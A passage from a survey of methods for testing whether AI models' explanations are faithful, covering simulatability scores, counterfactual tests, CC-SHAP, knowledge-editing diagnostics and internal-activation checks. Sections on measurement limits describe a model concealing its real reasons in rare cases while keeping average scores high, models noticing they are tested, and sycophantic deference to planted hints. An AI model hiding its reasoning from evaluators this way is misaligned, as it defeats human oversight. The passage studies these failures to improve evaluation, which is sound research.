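Hase, Zhang and Xie checked the observer by playing its role themselves on 600 cases. Their judgements of leakage correlated with the observer's at 0.53, but the correlation for the gain on individual cases was only 0.29. Crowd workers' ratings of explanations did not track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

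### Asking about a different input

Leakage matters less if the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation, the observer is instead given a different output and has to say how the input must change to produce it.

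Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation and calculated two scores:

precision = share of follow-up questions where the observer's prediction matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between the follow-up questions

Both scores leave out questions that the explanation does not settle. For example, "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks. For the heart patient's rule, precision would be the rule's ordinary precision on the patients tested, excluding those with typical angina because the rule doesn't apply to them. Generality would be similar to coverage, except that it measures how varied the cases are rather than how many there are.

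In one test, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, explaining that people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. It then said that pork belly is not hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions of this type, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no clear difference between explanations written before and after the answer. These figures have no baseline, and an observer that saw only the first answer would also predict many of the follow-up answers correctly, so precision alone doesn't show what the explanation added.

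Precision was almost uncorrelated with plausibility (about 0.01), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict.

Some predictions also depend on knowledge that is not in the explanation. In one of their sample prompts, a model reasons that a bee hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea 1 gram, so the two would not balance on a scale. The follow-up question is whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. An observer who knows that a dollar bill weighs about a gram will predict "yes". But if the model's figure for the bill is 3 grams, it will compare the weights as before and answer "no". The observer's wrong prediction will then count against the explanation, even though the model followed it exactly.

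Chen and colleagues accept this and have their observers stick to what the model wrote, even if it is false, and fill any gaps with human knowledge, because finding out what the model believes about every object would take too long. This is sensible for measuring comprehension, since a human reader would fill the gaps in the same way and be wrong. But if the test is used to measure faithfulness, it mixes errors in the explanation with differences in background knowledge.

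Predictions are harder to score when the output is a whole text. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into small claims, such as "the summary should include the key event", and checked how many held for the model's output on a new input. For GPT-4 Turbo, 81% to 89% of the claims held for news summaries and 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. The medical result is less certain because the language model that split up the explanations got only 57% of that work right, compared with 96% for the news. The researchers suspect that the method suits tasks that depend on a general skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge.

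### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues combine a baseline like that of Hase and colleagues with follow-up inputs like those of Chen and colleagues. Each observer predicts the model's answer for an altered record twice. The first time, it sees the original record and the model's answer. The second time, it also sees the explanation. The score is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

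Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in observers' accuracy that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the observer has gained 10 of a possible 30 points, so NSG is 0.33. A rise from 90% to 93.3% gives the same score. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means that observers did better without the explanation. The score becomes unstable when the baseline is very high, because the possible improvement, which is the denominator, is then close to zero.

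Mayne and colleagues take the altered records from real data. They start with one row of a dataset, look for other rows that differ from it in at most two features, and make sure these include a mix of true outcomes. For the man with chest pain, a suitable match is a patient with high blood pressure and borderline high cholesterol who is otherwise the same. Such a patient is medically plausible, which is not guaranteed when a language model invents the changes. He is also so similar to the original patient that the observer rarely needs the kind of outside knowledge that the dollar-bill example required.

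They used seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Each supplied 1,000 pairs of inputs, for a total of 7,000. They tested 18 models and averaged the predictions of five observers. Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Some examples:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
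|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

A model with only four billion parameters scored highest. Very small models did worse, but above a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for the user helped observers more than the reasoning traces, which were over five times as long.

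No explanation could have brought these scores to 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit by asking two models every question many times. An observer that always predicted the most common answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 35.6%. For the largest Gemma model, the limit was 91.0% and the explanations achieved 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for well under half of the shortfall from 100%.

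The average also combines very different results across topics. NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where six of the models scored significantly below zero. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

In one of these dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation was that it follows a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly, and the explanation did not indicate that gender mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this question.

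Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the larger models in their comparison. The explanation may not always be at fault, since all five observers will occasionally be wrong about a model that answers at random, whatever its explanation. The rate is still useful to report alongside NSG, which is an average and can't show how often readers would be badly misled.

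### Explanations written by other models

An explanation might help only because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease that any competent model could make. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family and excluded observers related to either model.

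| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every family, even when the other model was stronger, and the 95% intervals for the differences all excluded zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, knowledge that an outsider could not get from the input and the answer.

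Explanations from other models achieved between 88% and 95% of the NSG of the models' own explanations, so the difference is real but small. Most of the benefit comes from what another capable model would have written about the same case and answer, and only a few points can be due to self-knowledge. A positive NSG is therefore weaker evidence that a model is reporting on its own decision.

It is also unclear what kind of self-knowledge the few points reflect. The models might be able to observe their own processing to some extent. Access to their own reasoning traces could contribute, but it can't be the whole cause because the Gemma models have no such traces and still had an advantage. In an online summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that models learn facts about themselves during training. For example, a model might have learned that it generally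 gives age a lot of weight, and write this in its explanation without any access to how it reached the particular answer. The model doesn't need any self-knowledge if the same opinions about cardiology shape both its answers and its explanations.

### From better prediction to faithfulness

How much an explanation helps depends on the observer. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the three weaker observers were right 65% to 68% of the time without explanations, and explanations added 11 to 12 points. The two stronger observers started at 78% to 79% and gained about five points. The difference remains after dividing by the possible improvement. Calculated from the published accuracies, NSG is 33% to 36% for the weaker observers and about 24% for the stronger ones, though the stronger observers made predictions for only a sixth as many pairs. The observers broadly agreed on which models had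 the better explanations, so the rankings of the models are more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

Part of the gain also came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that did not occur. When the altered record left the model's answer the same, observers still predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. Mayne and colleagues therefore regard the accuracy with explanations as closer to the truth. But a text that merely made observers less inclined to expect a change would also have reduced these errors, without being faithful. The comparison with other models' explanations helps address this problem, since those explanations are given for the same answer and should make observers similarly less inclined to expect a change.

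In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that the observer's ability mattered even more. On yes-or-no questions, explanations improved a weaker observer's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Observers could decline to guess, so some of the improvement may have come from being more willing to answer. The benefit to model observers may also not carry over to people. The 28 human participants improved by only two points, although their confidence rose sharply.

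In the same study, the gains from explanations depended heavily on the choice of follow-up questions. Hong and Roth had three language models write some questions and made others through controlled edits, such as replacing a key term, changing "all" to "some", or adding a relevant fact. Replacing a term usually produced the largest gains for the weaker observer, while changing the quantifier was among the best methods for the stronger one. Adding a fact left the stronger observer little to gain, because it already predicted 63% of those answers without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one. An evaluator could therefore make the same explanations look valuable or nearly useless by choosing different questions. Hong and Roth do not claim that these gains show faithfulness.

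The choice of follow-up inputs also determines whether the test can catch an explanation that cites a feature correlated with the one the model used, such as blood pressure instead of age. Mayne and colleagues use pairs of inputs that differ in only one or two features, so some pairs will change age but not blood pressure. This is a good reason to prefer their method over follow-up questions that change every feature at once, but it works only if the dataset contains enough such pairs.

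Even with a good set of inputs, the score is an average, so very different explanations can score the same. Suppose an observer predicts 70 of 100 altered records correctly without an explanation. One set of explanations might correct ten errors and cause none, while another might correct 18 and cause eight. Both raise accuracy to 80% and have an NSG of 0.33, but the second set would mislead a doctor about eight patients the doctor would otherwise have judged correctly. Reporting corrections and new errors separately would show the difference.

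A model with an incentive to mislead could exploit this. Suppose its explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, but in 1% of cases the explanation conceals the real reason and the observer always predicts wrongly. If those cases are otherwise typical, accuracy falls only to 79.2% and NSG to 0.31, even though they might be the only cases anyone needed to know about.

There is little sign of such concealment in the ordinary tasks. When predicting income, models were more likely to mislead observers about the effects of education and occupation than about those of sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant information. This explains the moral dilemmas less well, because training a model to appear even-handed may discourage it from mentioning gender. Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithfulness in harmless settings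 relates to faithfulness when a model is trying to hide something. They also saw occasional signs that models recognized they were being tested, which would make good behaviour during the test less informative.

A low score does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful either, because an accurate explanation can be too hard for the observer to use. NSG is best understood as evidence about whether an explanation gives a particular observer true information about the model's behaviour on particular inputs. An explanation may do this because it is faithful, but there are other possible reasons.

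### Training models to explain themselves predictably

If observers can score explanations automatically, developers can train models to get better scores. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020 by training a model and its observer together, with a penalty for leakage. In one case, the share of leaking explanations fell from 86% to 75%, but only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

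A more successful method is that of Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. For planted hints, it works as follows:

1. The researchers add a hint to a question, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and get the model's answers with and without it.
2. An observer reads the reasoning trace for the question with the hint and predicts the answer without it.
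3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own trace to be open about the hint's influence. It has up to ten attempts to write one from which the observer predicts correctly.
4. Training makes traces that pass more likely and traces that fail less likely.

The model gets no credit for resisting the hint. In one example, a user says she ate the last donut after her husband had said he wanted it, and suggests that this was not wrong. Before training, the model agreed and reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it still agreed, but in its trace it first argued that the act was wrong and then stated that it would change its answer to match the user's opinion.

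Hase and Potts measure success with

G-mean = √( recall × (1 − false-alarm rate) )

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the observer identifies as influenced, and a false alarm is an uninfluenced answer that it identifies as influenced. Accuracy would be misleading because, when hints rarely change an answer, an observer can score well by never identifying an answer as influenced. On one dataset, training raised recall from 12% to 87% with a false-alarm rate below 3%. If that rate were exactly 3%, G-mean would rise from 0.34 to 0.92. The headline improvement of 35 points is in G-mean, although the abstract calls it accuracy.

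For ordinary follow-up questions, the improvement was only about two points, and not all of it came from the traces. On two of the four datasets, observers that never saw the traces also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict. On the other two, the contribution of the traces grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0.

The models also learned something fairly specific. The training carried over to new hints, but not between hints and ordinary questions. It barely helped with hints that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. G-mean rose from 53% to 57% for these hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. A model trained this way might admit that it deferred to a colleague's suggested diagnosis and still fail to mention the patient's age.

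Training could have produced the large gain on hints by changing how the models reach their answers, rather than by making them better at observing themselves. A trace comes before the answer, so a model that writes "I will adjust my answer to match the user's opinion" may then do so because it wrote that sentence. The explanation would still be accurate, and just as useful to someone who monitors the traces.

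### Labels for parts of a network

Researchers use the same kind of test on short descriptions of a network's internal units. For example, a single artificial neuron might have the label "responds to pets". An observer reads the label and predicts which inputs will activate the unit strongly, and the evaluator compares these predictions with the actual activations. In a less demanding variant, the observer only picks out the texts that activate the unit.

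Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the choice of score matters a lot. Their example has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds to the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the unit, and overlap is the number of pictures that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

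| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, recall alone can't distinguish the correct label "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision alone can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog". A very common evaluation measures only recall, because people look only at strongly activating inputs and judge whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by making labels much too narrow or much too broad. Only five reliably gave these labels worse scores: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

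A label can also pass a sound test and still tell us little about the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a randomization test on such labels, comparing trained language models with randomized copies. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many units that are mostly inactive, and had a language model label the units. In many settings, the labels for the randomized networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Units in the randomized networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, which is easy to describe accurately. Such a label correctly predicts when a unit is active, but it doesn't show that the unit does anything the network learned to do or affects the network's answers.

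## Do the metrics detect unfaithful explanations?

Heap and colleagues' experiment with randomized networks tested the metric as much as the labels, and faithfulness metrics need the same kind of test. If a metric gives the heart patient's written reason a score of 0.44, researchers can't tell whether the score is right, because they don't know what caused the answer. They can only check the metric by trying it on explanations whose faithfulness they already know.

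For attribution maps, it is easy to make an explanation that is known to be bad. In 2022, Chan and colleagues filled maps with random numbers and counted how often a metric gave the real map a higher score than the random one. They called this share the metric's diagnosticity:

D = P( score of u > score of v | u is more faithful than v )

A metric that scores explanations at random gets 0.5. The bad explanation v must be fluent, relevant and known to be false about this particular model. Random words don't work because they could score low just for being unreadable, and a sensible sentence borrowed from another patient's explanation might also be true of this patient.

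### Consistent outputs and inner workings

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most of these metrics measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The counterfactual test and similar tests check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, but don't examine how the model reached its answer.

A model could be self-consistent and still give unfaithful explanations. One part of the network might produce the answers while another part, which has learned to predict what sort of answers those will be, produces matching explanations. Passing a test may also mean only that nobody has yet found the edit that exposes an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare this kind of testing to a police interrogation, which might take hours. They would prefer something like a lie detector, which reads signals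 the suspect cannot easily suppress (though real lie detectors are unreliable).

They also ran seven existing tests and one of their own on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On sentence pairs, 1% to 65% of one Llama 2 model's explanations counted as faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2, an old and weak model, scored 100% on two tests and 0% on three others. Its answers stayed the same after nearly all the edits, which some tests count as a sign of faithfulness and others as a sign of unfaithfulness.

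These disagreements show that the tests can't all be measuring the same quality, but one of them could still be right. The results also differ partly because some tests examine explanations written before the answer and others examine those written after it. The argument against judging faithfulness from outputs depends on the definition of faithfulness. If a faithful explanation is one that helps people predict the model's behaviour, as Mayne and colleagues hold, then outputs are the right thing to test. The argument is strongest for a model that is trying to deceive, since it could keep its outputs consistent on every input an evaluator is likely to try.

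Parcalabescu and Frank regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness, so failing a consistency test should at least be informative. But Zaman and Srivastava (2026) warn in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation is not unfaithful merely because it never mentions a planted hint.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's own metric, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input that drive the answer with the parts that drive the explanation. It uses Shapley values, which credit each input word with its average effect on the output when it joins different subsets of the other words. For the explanation, the method calculates these values for every word the model generates and averages them. It scales the values so that their absolute sizes add up to 1. If aⱼ is input word j's share for the answer and eⱼ its share for the explanation,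 then

CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / √( Σ aⱼ² × Σ eⱼ² )

This is the cosine similarity of the two lists, and it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the heart patient's age mostly drives the answer, while his chest pain mostly drives the explanation:

| Finding | Share for the answer | Share for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chest pain | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No exercise-induced angina | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Age | 0.7 | 0.1 |

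The score is 0.22 / √(0.54 × 0.46) ≈ 0.44. With identical shares it would be 1.

With CC-SHAP, nobody has to invent edits or judge what the explanation means, the scores barely vary between runs, and each example takes about four minutes. But the self-consistency argument still applies, as Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge. The method calculates Shapley values by hiding parts of the input and recording the outputs, so it still treats the network as a closed box. The partly hidden inputs are also as unnatural as those in deletion tests.

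A more basic problem is that CC-SHAP doesn't account for what the explanation says. If the model relies on the man's age but writes, "His age made no difference," the age in his record would probably strongly influence that sentence, as it did the answer, so a false denial could score well. The average scores for all models and tasks fell between −0.37 and 0.35. CC-SHAP agreed most often with the counterfactual test, but their correlation never exceeded 0.42 for any model and task.

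### Two models, one answer, different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found a way to make fluent explanations that are known to be false. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, works like this:

1. They edit a language model's knowledge in two ways. One copy learns that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other learns that she is a lawyer.
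2. They ask both copies whether Rihanna is a singer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons.
3. They write an explanation for each copy. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" should be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.
4. They run a metric on the first copy with both explanations, and count how often the right one gets the higher score.

In most experiments, the "edit" was just a new fact at the start of the prompt, with an instruction to use it. The researchers also tried MEMIT, which changes the model's weights.

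Checking facts is the simplest of their four tasks. In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...", and one copy of the model contains false information about which cities are capitals. That copy can still answer "France" because Paris is a city there. In the counting task, the model counts the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The answer is two, even if an edit makes the model classify the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture. The fourth task requires several steps of reasoning and has 200 questions.

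They tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Four of the metrics alter a reasoning trace by cutting off part of it, replacing it with dots, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it. The first three rate a trace as more faithful when the model's confidence changes more, while the paraphrasing metric does so when it changes less. The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen, then Gemma.

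| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Counterfactual test | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Cutting the trace short | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
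| Inserting a mistake | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

No metric did well across all models and tasks. Replacing the trace with dots picked the right explanation 82% of the time for Qwen on the facts task and 28% for Gemma, much worse than guessing. Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric, with all eight scores above 0.5, though only five significantly. No metric was significantly better than guessing on the task with several steps.

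The zeros come from ties, which diagnosticity counts as failures. The counterfactual test can only return "faithful" or "unfaithful", and an inserted adjective is unlikely to appear in either of the prepared explanations, so both get the same verdict. If ties counted as half, the test would score about 0.5, meaning it can't separate these explanations.

Simulatability has a similar limitation. An observer who reads that Rihanna is a researcher and one who reads that she is a lawyer will both predict "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The version with follow-up questions might do much better, because the two copies should disagree about whether Rihanna is a lawyer, but Zaman and Srivastava didn't test it.

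Versions of the four trace metrics that measure the change in confidence did far better than yes-or-no versions. On analogies, for example, the score for replacing the trace with dots rose from 0.004 to 0.554. Much of that gain must come from breaking ties, since 0.554 is only slightly better than guessing.

### Did the edits work?

These results assume that each edited copy actually uses the new fact. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether the copy gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other one. It nearly always did on the facts task, but less often on the tasks that involved counting or several steps. On the analogies task it did so less than half the time, probably because the edits contradicted very well-known facts about capitals. CC-SHAP's 0.94 on that task, its best result, is therefore hard to interpret.

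The check is also weak evidence when it succeeds. If the prompt contains "Rihanna is a researcher", the model could easily repeat this whether or not it used it to answer. The facts task offers better evidence, because an unedited model should answer that Rihanna is a singer. If the edited copy answers "no", the edit has probably taken effect. The counting task doesn't provide this evidence, because its answer is the same with and without the edit.

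Zaman and Srivastava report that switching to MEMIT made little difference, because the metrics' scores under the two editing methods correlated at 0.90 to 0.96. But much of that correlation comes from the two metrics that score near zero. Without them, the published scores correlate at −0.37 for facts and 0.15 for counting. The correlation remains high only for analogies (0.89), where the edits were least reliable. On the facts task, the score for the metric that replaces the trace with dots fell from 0.82 to 0.46. A metric's success in this framework can therefore depend on how the researchers edited the model.

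Larger models didn't consistently give better results either. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, paraphrasing improved from 0.74 to 0.94 for counting but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 for analogies.

Researchers can also get known answers by designing tasks whose output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, used such tasks to label 3,066 reasoning traces from ten models. Most metrics were close to chance, and they got worse on longer traces. The best metric had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For single steps, the best score was 0.59. Neither metric kept its advantage in other settings. This is more convincing than the editing experiments alone because it reaches a similar result without editing anything.

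*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) relies on people's labels instead. On logic questions, the test that inserts mistakes agreed with those labels with a kappa of 0.06 to 0.30, depending on the model. These figures are noisy, since random guessing scored −0.15 for one model when it should score about zero. People can't see what a model computed, so their labels are weaker evidence than a designed task. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) also found that the benchmark's documentation had swapped the meanings of its label codes.

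*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model to do better on one metric often doesn't help with the others when that metric works by altering the reasoning text. Training on metrics tied to the knowledge stored in the model gave more consistent gains. These results suggest that the metrics don't all measure one underlying quality, since training on one should otherwise help with the others.

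### Looking for the explanation inside the network

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, respond to the self-consistency argument by examining the network's internal activity. A second language model first lists the concepts that an explanation cites. The researchers then look for each concept in a chosen part of the network, and calculate

faithfulness = concepts that pass the internal test / concepts cited

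The researchers use two different internal tests. The first is for questions that take two steps, such as "The father of the spouse of Carol Chomsky is ...". One model correctly answered "William Chomsky", but its explanation named Morris Halle as her husband. The researchers copied the model's internal activity into a new prompt to get a description of what that activity represented, and the model described Noam Chomsky, her actual husband. The explanation counted as unfaithful because "Morris Halle" did not appear anywhere in the decoded activity.

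The second test is for sorting news articles and legal clauses into categories. To find the concept "sports events", the researchers average the network's activity over texts that contain it and subtract the average over texts that don't. The difference is a direction c. They then remove more and more of it while the model processes a text:

h′ = h − λc, with λ rising from 0 to 1

Here h is the internal activity at one layer. If the model's confidence in its answer drops steadily as λ rises, the concept mattered. (The January 2026 preprint defines importance as the slope of this line and counts positive values. A supporting concept would have a negative slope, so the sign has to be reversed for the score to work as described.)

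The figures below are the average faithfulness of explanations for right answers, then wrong ones.

| Model | Two-step questions | News | Legal clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48%, 58% | 55%, 65% | 59%, 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61%, 55% | 96%, 92% | 56%, 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69%, 60% | 74%, 72% | 53%, 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 51%, 33% | 87%, 84% | 95%, 84% |

Explanations of right answers scored higher in nine of the 12 comparisons. Larger Gemma models did better on two-step questions but not on the other tasks.

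The two internal tests support different conclusions. If removing a concept weakens the answer, that is evidence that the model used the concept. Finding "Noam Chomsky" in the network's activity shows only that the information was there, and the model might have reached "William Chomsky" by another route. Failing to find a concept is also ambiguous. On a harder set of two-step questions, Gemma 2 27B's explanations of right answers named the correct intermediate step 73% of the time, but the decoder found that step only 36% of the time. The model may have taken shortcuts and made up its explanations afterwards, or the decoder may have missed steps that were there.

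The method assumes that a network stores each concept as a single direction, and the researchers left out texts with concepts they could not detect this way. It also assumes that they searched the right part of the network. For two-step questions, they searched seven layers at one word, chosen based on earlier research. Searching fewer layers changed the results by only about ten percentage points, which suggests that the results don't depend heavily on the number of layers but doesn't show that the location was right. Similar concepts are also hard to separate. "Sports events" and "athletic competitions" probably have almost the same direction, so removing one would remove much of the other.

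Even if every assumption holds, the score depends only on the concepts that an explanation mentions. An explanation that cites chest pain and omits age gets the full score if chest pain had some influence, whether or not age did too. The score therefore misses omissions that planted hints and altered inputs can reveal.

Bhan and colleagues compared how well NeuroFaith and two older approaches locate errors. If an explanation is faithful and names the wrong husband, telling the model who the husband is should fix the answer. NeuroFaith did best in six of nine comparisons on 352 examples. In one of those six, its score was negative, meaning that the explanations it marked as faithful were worse at locating the error than those it marked as unfaithful, but the other methods scored even lower. This is modest support for a method that examines the model's inner workings much more directly than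 CC-SHAP does.

Internal signals look promising as detectors. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracked how information changed inside the network during reasoning. Its method generally beat the older metrics on both FaithCoT-Bench and the benchmark of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

### When the model is a known rule

Rule explanations allow a cleaner check because researchers can build the model being explained as a rule too. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) did this with 1,000 artificial credit classifiers. Each was a single rule with two, four, six or eight conditions, which the explanation methods had to recover. With six conditions, only 7.8% of the rules from Anchors and 1.3% of those from MinSetCover were consistent, meaning that the classifier gave the same answer everywhere the rule applied.

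This standard is stricter than Anchors' usual 95% precision, which lets Anchors drop a condition that hardly ever changes the answer. The low figure is still useful, because a reader might easily mistake an anchor for the model's actual rule.

Real models are rarely a single rule. For a more realistic test, researchers can plant a rule in the training data, such as "all French messages are spam", and train an ordinary model on it. But the model may learn something other than the planted rule. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a trained network whose decisions disagree with the importance scores built into its data. An explanation that matched those scores would be wrong about the network. *AIDE* (2024) therefore measures how well the model has learned each rule before judging any explanation of it.

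Even a fully known model can have more than one correct explanation. Suppose a decision tree predicts heart disease only for patients who are over 60 and have high blood pressure. The tree can check either age or blood pressure first and give the same answer for every patient. For a 45-year-old man with normal blood pressure, the age-first version stops after checking his age, and the other version stops after checking his blood pressure. If the evaluator's answer key comes from the age-first version, "his blood pressure is normal" counts as a mistake, although it also guarantees the answer.

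*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) found many such duplicates among the best trees for four real datasets, including pairs in which the same variables had very different importance. Marques-Silva (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, shows that detecting duplicates by reducing each tree to its shortest logical formula can take exponentially long. Comparing two trees directly is much faster. According to *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026), the time grows with the square of the number of end points.

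An evaluator can avoid penalizing the second explanation by checking whether it guarantees the answer rather than whether it matches the answer key. That is fair if faithfulness concerns only what the model computes. If it concerns how the model reaches its answer, "his blood pressure is normal" is a false explanation of the first tree, which did not check his blood pressure. The evaluator can see this by looking at the order of the tree's checks. A metric that uses only outputs must give the explanation the same score for both trees, however many patients the evaluator tries.

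## Experiments with people who read rules and written reasons

Researchers test whether an explanation helps readers by giving them the explanation and a task, then recording what they do.

### What the experiments measure

Suppose 60 doctors use a model's advice to diagnose heart patients, and half of them also see the rule about chest pain and exercise. The researchers could measure at least seven things.

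| Measure | What the doctor does | What the researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Predicts the model's answer for a new patient | The model's answer |
| Decisive factor | Names the finding that decided the model's answer | How the model works |
| Spotting errors | Judges whether the model's answer is right | The true diagnosis |
| Decision accuracy | Makes a diagnosis after seeing the advice | The true diagnosis |
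| Following wrong advice | Makes a diagnosis after seeing wrong advice | The model's answer |
| Response time | Any of these tasks | A clock |
| Self-rated understanding | Rates statements such as "I understood the reasoning" | Nothing |

Researchers measure comprehension by asking participants to predict the model's output or name the factor that decided it. They measure usefulness by how often participants spot the model's errors, make correct decisions and follow wrong advice. To score answers about the deciding factor, researchers need to know how the model works, so they often use a simple system whose rules they wrote themselves.

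Experiments on rules often use an easier task, in which people check whether an output follows from the explanation. Researchers then score the answers against the explanation, so a reader can get full marks even if the rule is wrong about the model.

Decision accuracy is harder to interpret than it looks. For a yes-or-no decision,

decision accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

where p is the share of advice that is right, A is the share of right advice that people follow, and W is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Appropriate reliance means a high A and a low W. Suppose an explanation is merely persuasive and raises A from 70% to 80% and W from 50% to 60%. If the model is right for 90% of patients, accuracy rises from 68% to 76%, although the doctors have become no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model is right for half of them, accuracy stays at 60%. An experiment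 with an accurate model can therefore make a persuasive explanation look useful.

### Rules for insulin doses

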